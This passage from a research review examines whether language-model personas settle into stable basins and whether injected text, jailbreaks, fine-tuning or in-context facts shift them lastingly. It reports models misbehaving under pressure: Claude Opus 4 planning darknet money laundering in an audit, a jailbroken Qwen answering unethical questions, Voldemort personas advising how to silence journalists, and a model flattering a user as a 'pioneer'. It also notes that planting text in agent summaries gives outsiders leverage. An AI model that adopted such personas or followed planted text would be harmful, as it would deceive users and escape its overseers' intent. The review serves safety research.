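The score therefore exceeds 1 however the models behave. Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that. Nemotron's endpoints typically lie about 0.61 from their centre, while the centre of the nearest other model, Gemini Flash, is only about 0.34 away. The score can't establish that two regions are separate, but a low score doesn't prove that they overlap either, because two broad clouds of points in 384 dimensions can differ cleanly along a few of them.

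A second statistic, the silhouette score, gives weak support for grouping by model. It runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when endpoints are closer to their own group than to others. Grouping by model scored 0.066, and grouping by topic scored −0.032. The model score is small, though chance alone would rarely produce it. The low topic score was expected because Ko and Geiping had subtracted the topic averages.

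If a model's region were a simple attractor, debates on different topics should also become more alike as they go on. They did for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, but the spread across topics grew for the other five models, by a factor of 2.6 for Claude Opus. This growth is hard to interpret because the first-turn spread is exactly the same for six of the models, so it probably reflects the shared opening statements rather than the models' own first replies. The repeated seeds are better evidence of settling than any of these statistics.

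Even a perfect separation between models would leave the question of escape open, because each model might still have only one basin.

### Partners that pull

Mixed play, in which different models talk to each other, gives a first idea of how easily a model leaves its usual region. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model's endpoint moved from its own self-play endpoint towards its partner's, with 0 for no movement and 1 for the whole distance. Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27 on average, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67. Often one partner moved further than the other. When Nemotron debated Haiku, for example, Nemotron moved further by 0.54. Partners usually ended closer together than their self-play endpoints were. The gap shrank by 23.6% on average, ranging from 68.0% for the two small GPT models to −1.3% for Grok and Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart.

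Some of this pull would appear even if the partners had no influence. If a model's self-play debate happened to end unusually far from the partner's, a second debate would tend to end closer by chance, and the measure would count the difference as pull. Models that vary more from run to run would therefore seem easier to influence. Real influence is still likely, because the judge rated Haiku's partners as commenting on the conversation more than they had in self-play.

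A partner keeps pushing until the last turn, so these results are consistent with a shift that lasts only while the pushing continues. Replacing Haiku halfway through with a second copy of its partner would test whether the shift lasts without that push, but the study has no such condition.

### Spiritual bliss

Conversations with no set topic offer a better candidate for a second settled state within one model. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a report on the model's testing) describes what happened when two copies of the model talked freely. They began with greetings and questions about what it is like to be an AI, and later exchanged thanks and very short lines about unity and eternity, decorated with symbols. Across 200 such conversations of 30 turns each, the highest number of spiral emojis in one transcript was 2,725.

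Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. Ko and Geiping say that more than 90% of self-play conversations follow this course. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, Jake Eaton likened the process to a feedback loop. Ko and Geiping repeat a similar explanation from the writer Scott Alexander, that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth and small biases compound over many turns.

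Opus 4 also entered the bliss state even when it had been given a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. This happened within 50 turns in about 13% of Anthropic's automated audits of this kind. In one audit, the auditor tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, and the model began by planning a criminal network with darknet nodes and cryptocurrency laundering. By the middle of the conversation it was writing about the beauty of understanding the system, and by the end it was producing Buddhist phrases and single characters for "one" and "emptiness".

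Unlike the debates, these audits show one set of weights producing two very different and recognisable patterns, the ordinary assistant and the mystic. It is less clear whether both are attractors under the same conditions. If nearly all free conversations between two copies end in bliss, self-talk may have only one attractor, and the assistant may appear at the start only because the opening turns resemble ordinary use. In that case, the assistant would be the displaced state, and users' continued requests would keep the model in it.

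Anthropic's figures show how often conversations enter the blissful state, but not how hard it is to leave. An experimenter could test this by interrupting two models in that state with a programming problem, then letting them talk freely again. Even if they returned to spirals immediately, that would not be enough to show a basin, because the earlier spirals would still be in the transcript and could prompt the return.

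### Paraphrases that repeat every second round

Some experiments avoid the growing transcript by showing the model only its latest text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a text, then to paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. This process closely resembles a textbook dynamical system with the rule T(n+1) = P(T(n)), where T(n) is the text after n rounds and P is the model's paraphrasing.

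One might expect the wording to wander, since a long sentence has an enormous number of paraphrases. Instead, each version came to resemble the one two rounds earlier. In one run, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9, with most of the surrounding words alternating too. Wang and colleagues measured this with

τ = 1 − average of d(T(i), T(i−2))

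where d is the share of the text that one would have to edit to turn one version into the other. A perfect two-round cycle gives τ = 1. On English sentences, the scores included 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. For comparison, Wang and colleagues put the edit distance of a direct paraphrase at 0.68, which would correspond to a τ of 0.32.

They tried several ways of breaking the cycle:

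| Change | Effect on τ |
|---|---|
| Replace 5% of the text with synonyms after every round | 0.77 to 0.73 |
| Insert or delete 5% | 0.77 to 0.66 |
| Swap the order of 5% of the words | 0.77 to 0.62 |
| Demand more varied grammar and syntax in the prompt | 0.80 to 0.67 |

The cycle also persisted with prompts chosen at random from a set of four, and with four models alternating. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, weakened the cycle but didn't remove it, and beyond a certain point the text turned into nonsense. When the model was given the last two paraphrases and had to write one that differed from both, it settled into a cycle of three.

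The set-up made settling easier, because at each round the model produced ten candidates and the experimenters kept the most probable. Picking one of the ten at random weakened the cycle. The measure τ compares each text with the one two rounds back, so a run that an edit had moved into a new cycle would still have a high τ. The table therefore shows that cycling survives small edits, but not that a run returns to the same cycle.

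The model could not see its earlier versions of the text, so it can't have sustained the pattern by rereading them. This makes the experiment the cleanest evidence here that a model's outputs can settle. However, the attractors are modest. Each source text leads to its own pair of wordings, the instruction to preserve meaning keeps these pairs apart, and nothing in the experiment resembles a change of character.

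### What it takes to dislodge a run

Kaplanski tested how much outside text moves a settled run, and whether the run stays moved. In the main experiment, Kaplanski instructed gpt-4o-mini to continue a text for 30 steps. Each continuation, about 600 characters long, was added to the end of the text, and the result became the next input. After step 15, Kaplanski added a passage of 20 to 400 tokens, taken from a late step of another run that had begun with a different prompt. The paper calls these passages "adversarial", though they were not attacks. The experiment had 200 runs at each passage length, spread over five families of prompts (philosophical, practical, creative, reflective and emotional).

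Kaplanski again sorted the runs by their last 4,000 characters, this time into 12 groups. A separate model read the groups and identified register as the main difference between them. Some held sentimental stories, for example, and others held policy essays or technical tutorials. Undisturbed runs tended to settle. In longer loops of 40 steps, a simple classifier given only step 10 could predict which group a run would be in late in the loop with 73% accuracy, even for families of prompts it had not been trained on.

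Whether a run has "moved" can mean several things, so Kaplanski used four measures:

- Raw switching is the share of runs that end in a different group from an undisturbed twin with the same starting text.
- Net switching is raw switching minus the stochastic floor (the rate for two undisturbed twins).
- Escape (Kaplanski's "retained source-basin escape") requires a run to change group at the injection and to end outside its original group.
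- Staying ("destination-coherent persistence") requires a run to change group at the injection and to end in that same new group.

If a run switches from a tutorial to a sentimental story at the injection and ends as a policy essay, it counts as an escape but not as staying. Only the last two measures test for persistence, and neither has a floor subtracted.

In this version, the running text never exceeded 12,000 characters, because the software dropped the oldest part.

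| Tokens injected | Raw switching | Net switching (points) | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 | 7.0% |
| 120 | 63.0% | 28.3 | 9.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 | 16.0% |

Raw switching passes 50% at about 40 tokens, or roughly two sentences, but this overstates how easy the model is to redirect. The stochastic floor is 34.7%, so most of those switches would have happened anyway, and the net effect never exceeds 32.3 points. The 40-token figure is also imprecise. Three ways of estimating it gave 36, 41 and 52 tokens, and the interval around the last runs from 8.5 to 242 because the five families of prompts behaved so differently. In an earlier pilot with ten runs per cell, switching rose from 10% at 20 tokens to 90% at 200 with philosophical prompts, but hardly changed with reflective ones.

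The content of the passage mattered more than the interruption. In a smaller comparison of 50 runs for each type of text, 54% switched after text from another run, which could plausibly have been their own, compared with 24% after an off-topic encyclopaedia-style paragraph and 18% after a string of random words.

### Does the injected text have to stay in memory?

At 400 tokens, with the 12,000-character limit, 69 of the 200 runs changed group at the injection. By the end, 32 of them (16% of all runs) were still in the new group, 13 had gone back and 24 had moved to another group. Kaplanski's headline escape rate is about 36%, but these counts give 56 of 200, or 28% (the 32 that stayed plus the 24 that moved elsewhere), so most runs did not escape on either figure. The higher figure can't come from the same counts, because only 34.5% of the runs changed group at the injection.

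Kaplanski then repeated the experiment, raising the limit enough for the model to see the full history and extending the doses to 3,000 tokens.

| Tokens injected | Changed group at injection | Escape | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 31% | 18% |
| 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| 600 | 85% | 69% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 69% | 41% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

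The escape rate now passes 50% near 400 tokens and levels off between 75% and 80%. The rate of staying reaches 50% only near 1,500 tokens, with an interval of 41% to 61%. Kaplanski explains the contrast by noting that the shorter memory drops the injected text within 10 to 15 steps, after which the run drifts back to its natural basin. In the double-well model, the text in memory would be a constant push, and the lasting changes would be displacements held in place by that push.

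This explanation is plausible in general, but the paper's figures count against it at 400 tokens. A passage of that length is about 1,600 characters, and the 14 continuations after it add about 8,400, so at the end of the run the passage should still lie within the last 12,000 characters. The limit has mostly removed text from before it. The two versions also differ before the limit removes any text. At the injection, when the text still fits under the limit, 68% of runs changed group with full history and 34.5% with the limit. Among the runs that changed, nearly the same share ended outside their original group (78% with full history and 81% with the limit).

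At this dose, the longer memory seems not to have affected whether a change lasted. Kaplanski may have sorted each experiment's runs into groups separately, and the second sorting may have registered more of the same movements. Memory may well matter at higher doses, but Kaplanski did not run those doses with the limit in place.

Another experiment tests the role of the injected text more directly. In some runs, Kaplanski showed the model a passage for a single step and then removed it, keeping only the continuation the model had written after seeing it. This is a form of withdrawal test. The results below are raw switching rates from 50 runs per cell.

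| Loop | Tokens injected | Passage written into the running text | Passage shown once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | 80 | 54% | 40% |
| Continue the text | 200 | 70% | 36% |
| Paraphrase | 80 | 92% | 32% |
| Paraphrase | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Summarise, then negate | 80 | 90% | 18% |
| Summarise, then negate | 200 | 92% | 12% |

In the first loop, which keeps its history, showing the passage once led to switching rates of 40% and 36%, barely above the floor of about 35% from the larger experiment. The comparison is rough because each rate has an interval of about 13 points either way, but it suggests that most of the effect depended on the passage remaining in the text. A single continuation written under the passage's influence was usually not enough to sustain the change.

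The other two loops replace the old text with the newest output at every step, as the paraphrasing experiments did. They look extremely fragile in the third column because the passage replaces the model's output and becomes the whole of the next input, which amounts to starting a new run from a different text. When the model saw the passage only once and its own output became the next input, the rates fell by 60 to 80 points. Many AI agents periodically replace their history with a summary, and an outsider who can write into that summary would have the same advantage as the experimenter.

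### The dip at high doses

In the full-history results, the rate of staying falls from 51% at 1,500 tokens to 32% at 2,000, then rises to 41% at 3,000. If the dip is real, a stronger push sometimes produces a less stable change, which would be hard to square with the idea of a barrier. Kaplanski therefore looked for other causes of the dip.

The large doses combined outputs from other runs, six in the 1,500-token passages and twelve in the 3,000-token ones, so they might have scattered the runs in several directions. Repeating a single output to the same length rules this out, because it gave almost the same pattern (44%, 32% and 40%). However, escape fell to between 54% and 58% with the repeated passages, compared with 74% to 79% with the combined ones. Kaplanski suggests that the model recovers more easily from a single repeated signal.

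The timing of the measurement explained about half of the dip. A passage of 1,500 tokens is about 6,000 characters, so immediately after the injection the last 4,000 characters contain nothing that the model wrote, and the "new group" recorded then describes the passage. When Kaplanski recorded the new group three steps later, the gap between the middle dose and the average of its neighbours shrank from 14.0 points to 6.5.

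Most of the gap also closed in the 50-step extension described earlier. The share of runs that stayed in the new group at the 2,000-token dose rose from 31% to 46%, close to the 53% and 46% at the doses on either side. Kaplanski acknowledges designing this analysis after seeing the dip. The longer runs also provide some evidence of durability, since about half were in the new group 64 steps after the injection. But when Kaplanski sorted the original and extended runs together into fresh groups, that share was about 15% at all three doses. The dip disappeared under both sortings, but the estimate of how many runs stayed changed by a factor of three.

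### Conversations, and the limits of text groups

Most of these runs had no second speaker. Kaplanski also had the model play both sides of a dialogue between a curious user and a helpful agent, which was easier to disturb. After five tokens of off-topic text, the raw switching rate was 62%. Adding more text did not increase the effect, and on one version of the measure the rate fell from 70% at 20 tokens to 58% at 400. The 35% floor comes from the loops without a second speaker, so we can't tell how much of the switching in dialogue is chance.

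The dialogues also became harder to dislodge as they went on. An off-topic passage of 80 tokens led to switching in 78% of runs at step 15 and 52% at step 25. The conversation could have settled more deeply, or it could only have had less time left to diverge. The second explanation is somewhat less likely because runs without a second speaker showed no such decline.

The 12 groups may not be basins at all. When Kaplanski used a method that chooses the number of groups from the data, it found only two in the undisturbed loops that continue a text. Much of the switching may therefore be movement within one large basin. Under this second method, 39.5% of runs stayed in their new group after 400 tokens with the shorter memory, compared with 16% with 12 groups and 10% with four. All three figures are below half, but the differences between them show how much the apparent height of a barrier depends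 on how the experimenter defines the groups.

Kaplanski worked alone and got the main figures from gpt-4o-mini, a small and now dated model. A check on gpt-4.1-nano, also from OpenAI, reproduced the broad types of behaviour but did not repeat the measurements of dose and persistence. Larger models with firmer training might resist more, or they might follow plausible new text more readily. We can't tell which from these experiments.

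The groups also describe the text, not how the model would behave. A run that turns from a technical tutorial into a sentimental story changes group, but the model may still refuse the same requests. A model could also begin to comply with harmful requests while keeping the polite, explanatory register of an assistant, and sorting by register could easily miss the change.

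## Does a persona shift last once the conversation stops pushing for it?

A model can change character without changing the kind of text it writes, so studies of personas need other measurements. Some researchers question the model and have a second model grade its replies. Others measure its activations, for which Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis is the best-developed tool. Either method can detect a change of persona, but very few studies have stopped pushing for the change to see whether it lasts.

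### Finding the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, including "gamer", "oracle" and "hive". They wrote five system prompts (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation) for each role, and asked the model the same 240 questions under each prompt. A judge model discarded the replies that did not play the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get a vector for each role.

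Next they looked for the directions along which these vectors differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the differences. The strongest ran from bards, ghosts and bohemians to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and the roles had similar positions along it in all three models (correlations above 0.92). The default assistant was only 3% of the way in from one end of this direction, compared with 27% to 50% on the other leading directions. The Assistant Axis, which compares the default assistant with the average role, is a simpler version of the strongest direction.

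This map shows a model's position along the axis while it is being prompted to play a role. It can't show whether the model has basins, because the role prompt was in place for every reply. A set of 275 role prompts could produce a range of positions whether the model had one basin, several or none.

### Drift, and what the latest message explains

Lu and colleagues tracked movement over time by having other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The models under test stayed within the assistant's usual range during coding and writing help. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, they drifted far towards the other end, whichever model played the user. They moved when the user disclosed distress, pressed them to reflect on their own workings or demanded an account of inner experience,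 while requests for checklists, technical explanations and practical how-tos kept them in place.

The simulated users in the therapy and philosophy conversations kept pushing throughout, so the drift could be a temporary shift that each new message sustained or the start of a move into a new basin. The regression described earlier gives only weak evidence about which it was. The latest message explained most of the variation in a reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how that position changed since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues did not test whether the previous reply's position also predicted the current one, and the 10% figure is a poor substitute for that test.

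A model with no memory can come close to the published figures, and so can a model with memory. In the first, the position depends only on the latest message and on chance, with the message accounting for 65% of the variation. If successive messages were unrelated, the latest one would explain about 33% of the change between replies. But a user's successive messages tend to be similar, and if their pushes have a correlation of 0.5, the share drops to about 12%. The second model carries half of its previous position into each new reply. With a more consistent user (a correlation of 0.8) and a moderate amount of noise, the latest message explains about two-thirds of the position and 7% of the change.

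The strong effect of the latest message still favours held displacement over escape, since a model locked into a persona should stay there when the next message changes the subject. A better test would send the same next message to conversations that had reached different points on the axis. Another experiment in the paper comes close to this. In the first turn, the model played one of 275 roles and answered an unrelated question. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the assistant on the axis, the more often the second reply was harmful (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Something therefore carried over between turns, but the role prompt was still in the context and could have affected both replies directly.

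The closest this study comes to a withdrawal test is the conversation with Qwen mentioned earlier. It opened with a jailbreak that told the model to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, and at first the model consistently answered unethical questions. After enough requests for explanations, its position on the axis returned to the assistant's range, and it then refused a question about getting a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign of an "Assistant attractor".

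The model moved back while the jailbreak was still in the transcript, which is reasonable evidence that the broker persona was not very persistent. It is weaker evidence that the model returns by itself, since the questions may have caused the return. The return was also incomplete. In the other half of the runs, the model did not refuse even though its activations looked normal on the axis, so someone watching only the axis would have declared the recovery complete too early.

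### Three candidate basins

Beckmann and Butlin go further, proposing that a model's persona space has several basins with real boundaries between them. To count as a basin, a persona has to be privileged (the model tends to end up there) and sticky (it is hard to move the model out). They call the evidence partial and name the assistant, an "evil" persona and "Aura" as candidates. The name "Aura" comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who regularly gets emails from people who believe their chats have brought out a conscious being in a language model.

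| Candidate | Evidence that it is privileged | Evidence that it is sticky | Did the pressure stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Developers train models towards it, and conversations start there | Users have to push to get the model out | Partly, in the information-broker conversation |
| Evil | Fine-tuning on different narrow tasks leads to similar changes in activations | Counter-evidence works poorly on heavily fine-tuned models | No, the altered weights stayed in place |
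| Aura | Long conversations about consciousness reach it, and so does training on 600 short examples | Beckmann and Butlin say that leaving takes active pressure | No, the user kept pressing |

The assistant persona has the best case for being a basin, but users having to push a model out of it is not evidence about whether a second basin exists. Consider the rule dx/dt = −x + u, which has a single basin with its low point at 0. Under a constant push u, x settles at u, and when the push ends it returns to 0. Moving x away from 0 always takes a push, even though there is no other basin for it to settle in. Beckmann and Butlin also argue that models do not leave the assistant region spontaneously, which is hard to reconcile with the conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 that turned to spiritual bliss without anyone asking them to.

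The evidence about Aura comes from a conversation in which a simulated user kept insisting that Qwen was doing more than matching patterns. Qwen moved steadily away from the assistant end of the axis and ended up calling the user a pioneer. Activation capping prevented this. This shows that position on the axis influences the behaviour, but not that the Aura persona would have lasted after a change of subject, because nobody then gave Qwen an ordinary task, such as helping with a spreadsheet, to see whether the persona remained.

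The evidence that the evil persona is privileged is stronger. Beckmann and Butlin report that fine-tuning on bad medical advice and fine-tuning on extreme sports shifted models in highly correlated directions, much as two drugs turned HL-60 cells into the same cell type. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so this convergence may show where training leads a model rather than where the original model would settle.

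Beckmann and Butlin claim that a model which has become evil over the course of a conversation is hard to steer back. They cite *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), but the persona that study found hard to reverse was produced by fine-tuning.

### A persona from six harmless facts

*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* used questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and favourite music. No single answer identified him or contained anything objectionable. The researchers put varying numbers of these in the context, written as if the model were describing itself, and then asked the model who it was. The share of Llama 3.3 70B's replies that identified as Hitler rose steeply at around six facts and was close to 100% by fifteen. GPT-4.1 levelled off at about 90%. The models' answers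 to unrelated questions also got worse. On a broad set of 38 questions, Llama's average alignment score fell from about 91 out of 100 to about 74.

A sudden rise like this looks like a ball going over a ridge, but it doesn't require one. The team explains it with a model in which every fact adds to the log-odds that the speaker is Hitler. In the simplest version, the probability after k facts is

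p = 1/(1 + e^(−(b + ck)))

where b is the starting log-odds and c is the weight of each fact. With b at −6 and c at 1, p is about 5% after three facts, 50% after six and 95% after nine. The curve is steep, yet p depends only on how many facts are in the context. Deleting facts would take the model back down the same curve. If there were a second basin, the persona should instead survive the deletion of some of the facts that had produced it. The team did not run this test. It asked every question in a separate conversation with all the facts in place.

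One variation does suggest that the persona is easy to turn off. It mixed the Hitler facts with an equal number of statements from an ordinary AI ("As an AI, I don't have a birthplace") and put tags around the Hitler facts. When the final question had the same tags, the model identified as Hitler nearly every time. Without them, it stayed closer to the assistant, even though all the Hitler facts were still in the context. The format of the latest message could therefore switch the persona on or off. However, the untagged question also matched the format of the AI statements, so it partly pushed the model towards the assistant.

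The team used more of these AI statements as counter-evidence to steer back copies of GPT-4.1 that it had fine-tuned on 90 of the Hitler facts. The counter-evidence recovered 68% of the lost alignment in copies trained for two passes through the data, but only 14% in copies trained for five. This shows that a persona becomes harder to remove as training continues. The experiment did not test whether a persona built up in conversation also resists removal, and the researchers describe the in-context version as largely role-play.

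The method also failed for some subjects. Up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names produced essentially no change of persona, while facts about US presidents worked fairly well. A model seems to shift readily to characters that appeared often in its training data. That fits the idea of privileged regions, but if characters such as Abraham Lincoln each have one, there would have to be a great many.

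### When the representation of truth changes sides

A persona might last longer inside the model than in its replies. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for such internal changes in Gemma 3 27B. They used yes/no questions on basic science and similar subjects to find a direction in the activations that separates true answers from false ones. They wanted the direction to track truth rather than whatever the model was supposed to say, so they also fitted it to a game of "opposite day", in which the model gives wrong answers on purpose.

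The researchers then replayed whole conversations to Gemma. In one, the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, the false answers to questions about chakras lay further towards the "true" side than the correct ones did. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers to these questions also fell, from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. Reading the conversation as its own past was enough to cause these changes, even though Gemma had not written it. The results were much the same when the researchers had Gemma produce a similar conversation about consciousness.

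In another scripted conversation, two copies of a language model argued about whether they are conscious. The representation shifted back and forth depending on which side the model was voicing. This is hard to reconcile with a lasting persona shift. The growing transcript contained both sides, so a persona that had taken hold should have persisted for a while after the speaker changed.

The chakra conversation gave a more mixed result. The researchers added a final exchange in which the user reveals that the model was being evaluated and asks it to report any problems, and the scripted reply criticises the earlier answers. The representation moved much of the way back, but the true answers were still not clearly ahead. In both cases the researchers replaced one push with another and left the whole conversation in the context. The incomplete recovery could therefore reflect a persona that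 was slow to fade, or just the many pages about chakras still in the context.

The shift depended most on whether the model itself appeared to have spoken in the role. Content alone does not seem to explain it. When the model appeared to have written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, its representation of questions about the sun hardly moved. A story about a conscious language model had somewhat more effect, but still much less than the conversations.

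### Does a deep persona last longer?

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B fifteen personas in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* The personas were characters from the past who held beliefs we now know to be false. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible aether. The researchers compared false statements that each character would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

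A system prompt made Llama identify as the character every time, but internally the model still appeared to represent the character's false beliefs as false. The same was true after fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. On a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones, fine-tuning raised the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. Emergent misalignment raised statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28.

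Sturgeon and colleagues also had the models assert a false belief and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." This resembles the biologists' test of a small disturbance. The models fine-tuned on a character stood by the belief 14% of the time, compared with 56% for the emergently misaligned Llama. The character models often took the claim back while still speaking as the character, so the persona's manner of speaking was more stable than the belief.

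These results seem to conflict with those of Lampinen and colleagues, who saw truth representations reverse without any training. Part of the conflict disappears because the representations of general facts barely changed in their experiments either. The representations that reversed were of claims the model appeared to have been making for several turns, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues mostly tested isolated statements after a prompt. The two studies also used different models and different ways of reading the activations.

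In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the depth of a persona from the model's replies alone. They gave each persona two scores from 0 to 1, one for how firmly the model held to the identity and one for how far its values drifted towards harm. The test for the first score includes asking the model to step out of any character and say who is really speaking. The scores below are for GPT-4.1 playing Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books.

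| How the model became Voldemort | Depth of identity | Drift in values |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples in the context | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning that ties the persona to a special tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| A short system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version built from examples refused, while the version with the system prompt recommended turning the public against them.

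A system prompt produces the deepest persona of all by this measure, but a shallow one by the measure of Sturgeon and colleagues. Both results can be right, because a model may identify itself as Voldemort and give the advice he would give without any change in what it represents as true. Neither kind of depth is the same as persistence. The system prompt instructed GPT-4.1 to answer all later questions in character, and it was still there when the researchers asked the model to step out of character. The score of 0.99 shows that a standing instruction can outweigh a single request from the user, as we would expect if a strong push were holding the shift in place. Shortening the prompt to "You are Lord Voldemort." left the depth of identity at 0.85 but cut the drift in values to 0.18, so the behaviour varied with the strength of the push.

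*Personascope* also includes "Spiral", a mystical GPT-4o persona that a short seed prompt can bring out. Spiral scored 0.81 for depth of identity, yet it refused all 40 harmful requests. If Aura resembles Spiral, a model could take on a striking new identity while keeping many of the assistant's values, and it would be hard to treat the persona and the assistant as separate basins.

The scores should be read with some caution because most rest on eight samples per question and they depend heavily on wording. On one question about stepping out of character, the score was 0.80 with leading wording and 0 with open wording. Berczi and colleagues used the open versions for their main results. Scores also depend on the type of model. Under a system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a depth of only 0.35 as Voldemort, compared with 0.96 for Llama.

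### Taking the pressure out of the context

None of these studies deleted the text that had produced the persona. *Reset Is Not Recovery* tested deletion, but with false claims instead of personas. It removed a user's wrong arguments step by step in five combinations of model and dataset where those arguments had left an especially large gap.

| Arguments removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.462 |
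| The strongest | 0.408 |
| The medium and strongest | 0.278 |
| All | Near zero |

The result in the last row is close to inevitable, because a model with fixed weights returns nearly to its starting state once its context no longer contains the arguments. In the third row, the mildest arguments alone sustained 60% of the effect, so deleting only the worst part of a conversation may not reverse much of the shift.

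The informative test of whether a persona lasts is to remove the prompt that induced it but keep the conversation that followed. A software bug led to such a test. In February 2026, an agent named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user through the chat service Discord, began to refer to Paul as somebody else. It had been receiving automated "heartbeat" messages that told it to check for new tasks. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, found that the software included the description of Paul in the system prompt only on the first turn of a session, though it kept the conversation history on later turns.

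Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault deliberately. When the description stayed in the system prompt, none of 20 sessions failed, even after 15 heartbeats. When it was removed after the first turn, 37 of 40 sessions failed, and in 31 of those the agent treated Paul as a separate person. One heartbeat was enough to produce the failure, and more heartbeats did not make it more likely. Restoring the description for the test message fixed all 10 sessions in which it was tried. In another five sessions, the agent went from treating Paul as someone else to speaking as Paul within one conversation.

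The agents kept the persona while the prompt was present, dropped it almost at once when the prompt was removed, and took it up again when the prompt returned. Without the prompt, they went back to calling themselves Claude, the identity their developer had trained into them. This is how a model behaves when a prompt is only pushing it temporarily.

However, the sessions ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so removing Paul's description still left about 27,000 characters of Claude Code's own system prompt. That text probably pushed the model towards being Claude, so the withdrawal was not entirely neutral. The experiment also covers only one model and one software set-up, and the heartbeats came in quick succession instead of over days.

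In 20 sessions, Fraile Navarro replaced the heartbeats with a conversation between Paul and a person, full of details about the persona, and then removed the description. None of these agents disowned Paul. The transcript alone seemed enough to maintain the persona, at least for the next reply. It is unclear whether the human speaker or the persona details caused the different result, since the heartbeats lacked both.

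It is also unclear whether these 20 agents were still Paul, because Fraile Navarro only began asking agents directly who they were in later experiments. In one, the test message did not mention Paul by name, and all ten agents without the description replied normally but said they were Claude when asked. In another, the user contradicted agents that had disowned Paul, as the original user had done, and some resumed chatting as if nothing had happened. When asked who was speaking, one of 18 such agents answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had the description. Fraile Navarro revised the scoring after the graders disagreed about replies that mentioned both names, but the original scoring gave nearly the same contrast, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

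## What carries a changed persona from one turn to the next?

Fraile Navarro's agents kept identifying as Paul after the software removed Paul's description, but only if a conversation full of details about Paul came first. The weights had not changed and the description was gone, so the earlier conversation must have carried the persona into the next reply. It can do this only through attention, the part of the network that lets each new token draw on earlier ones.

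### How an old reply reaches a new one

Suppose a model has called itself a ghost in the machine, and the user now asks who it is. The software adds the question to the transcript, which still contains that remark. The KV cache already holds keys and values for every token of the remark, at every attention layer. Beckmann and Butlin compare a key to an index entry that indicates what kind of information a position holds, and a value to the information itself.

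Each new token forms a query, q, and an attention head compares it with all the stored keys. In the formula that Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, set out, the token at position j gets the weight

w(j) = exp(q·k(j) / √d)

where k(j) is its key and d is the length of the key. The head's output is then the weighted average of the values v(j):

output = Σ w(j)v(j) / Σ w(j)

The attention output feeds into the new token's activations, which later layers then process. If the new token's query matches the keys at the ghost remark, the values there pull the activations towards what the model was representing when it made the remark, and "ghost" becomes a more likely next word. Once the model has written "ghost" again, the new occurrence has its own keys and values, which later tokens can attend to.

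A lot of information travels this way. By Beckmann and Butlin's count, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 separate links to the past to make a prediction at token 101 (8 heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 earlier tokens), and each link carries 128 numbers. Some of this information never appears in the text. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model represented the word "rabbit" at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. It then used the plan from the cache at later tokens.

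Even so, the same model can normally recompute everything in the cache from the text. *KV-LTM* (Kfir, 2026) proposes storing the caches of old conversations as a personal assistant's long-term memory. At 30,000 tokens a day, a year of caches would take up 0.34 to 3.6 terabytes, compared with about 49 megabytes for the text. The proposal still treats the text as the authoritative record and the cache as a way to avoid rereading it.

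Steering is an exception, because a vector that is active while the model writes a reply changes both the words and the keys and values cached for them. If the cache is later rebuilt with steering off, the words stay but the altered keys and values are lost. Zhu and Zhu steered four models for only a short stretch, beginning at the last token of the prompt, and this often preserved much of the effect of steering the whole reply. They point out that the effect could persist through the altered activations or through the text the model went on to write. Rebuilding the cache with steering off partway through a reply would show how much each contributes.

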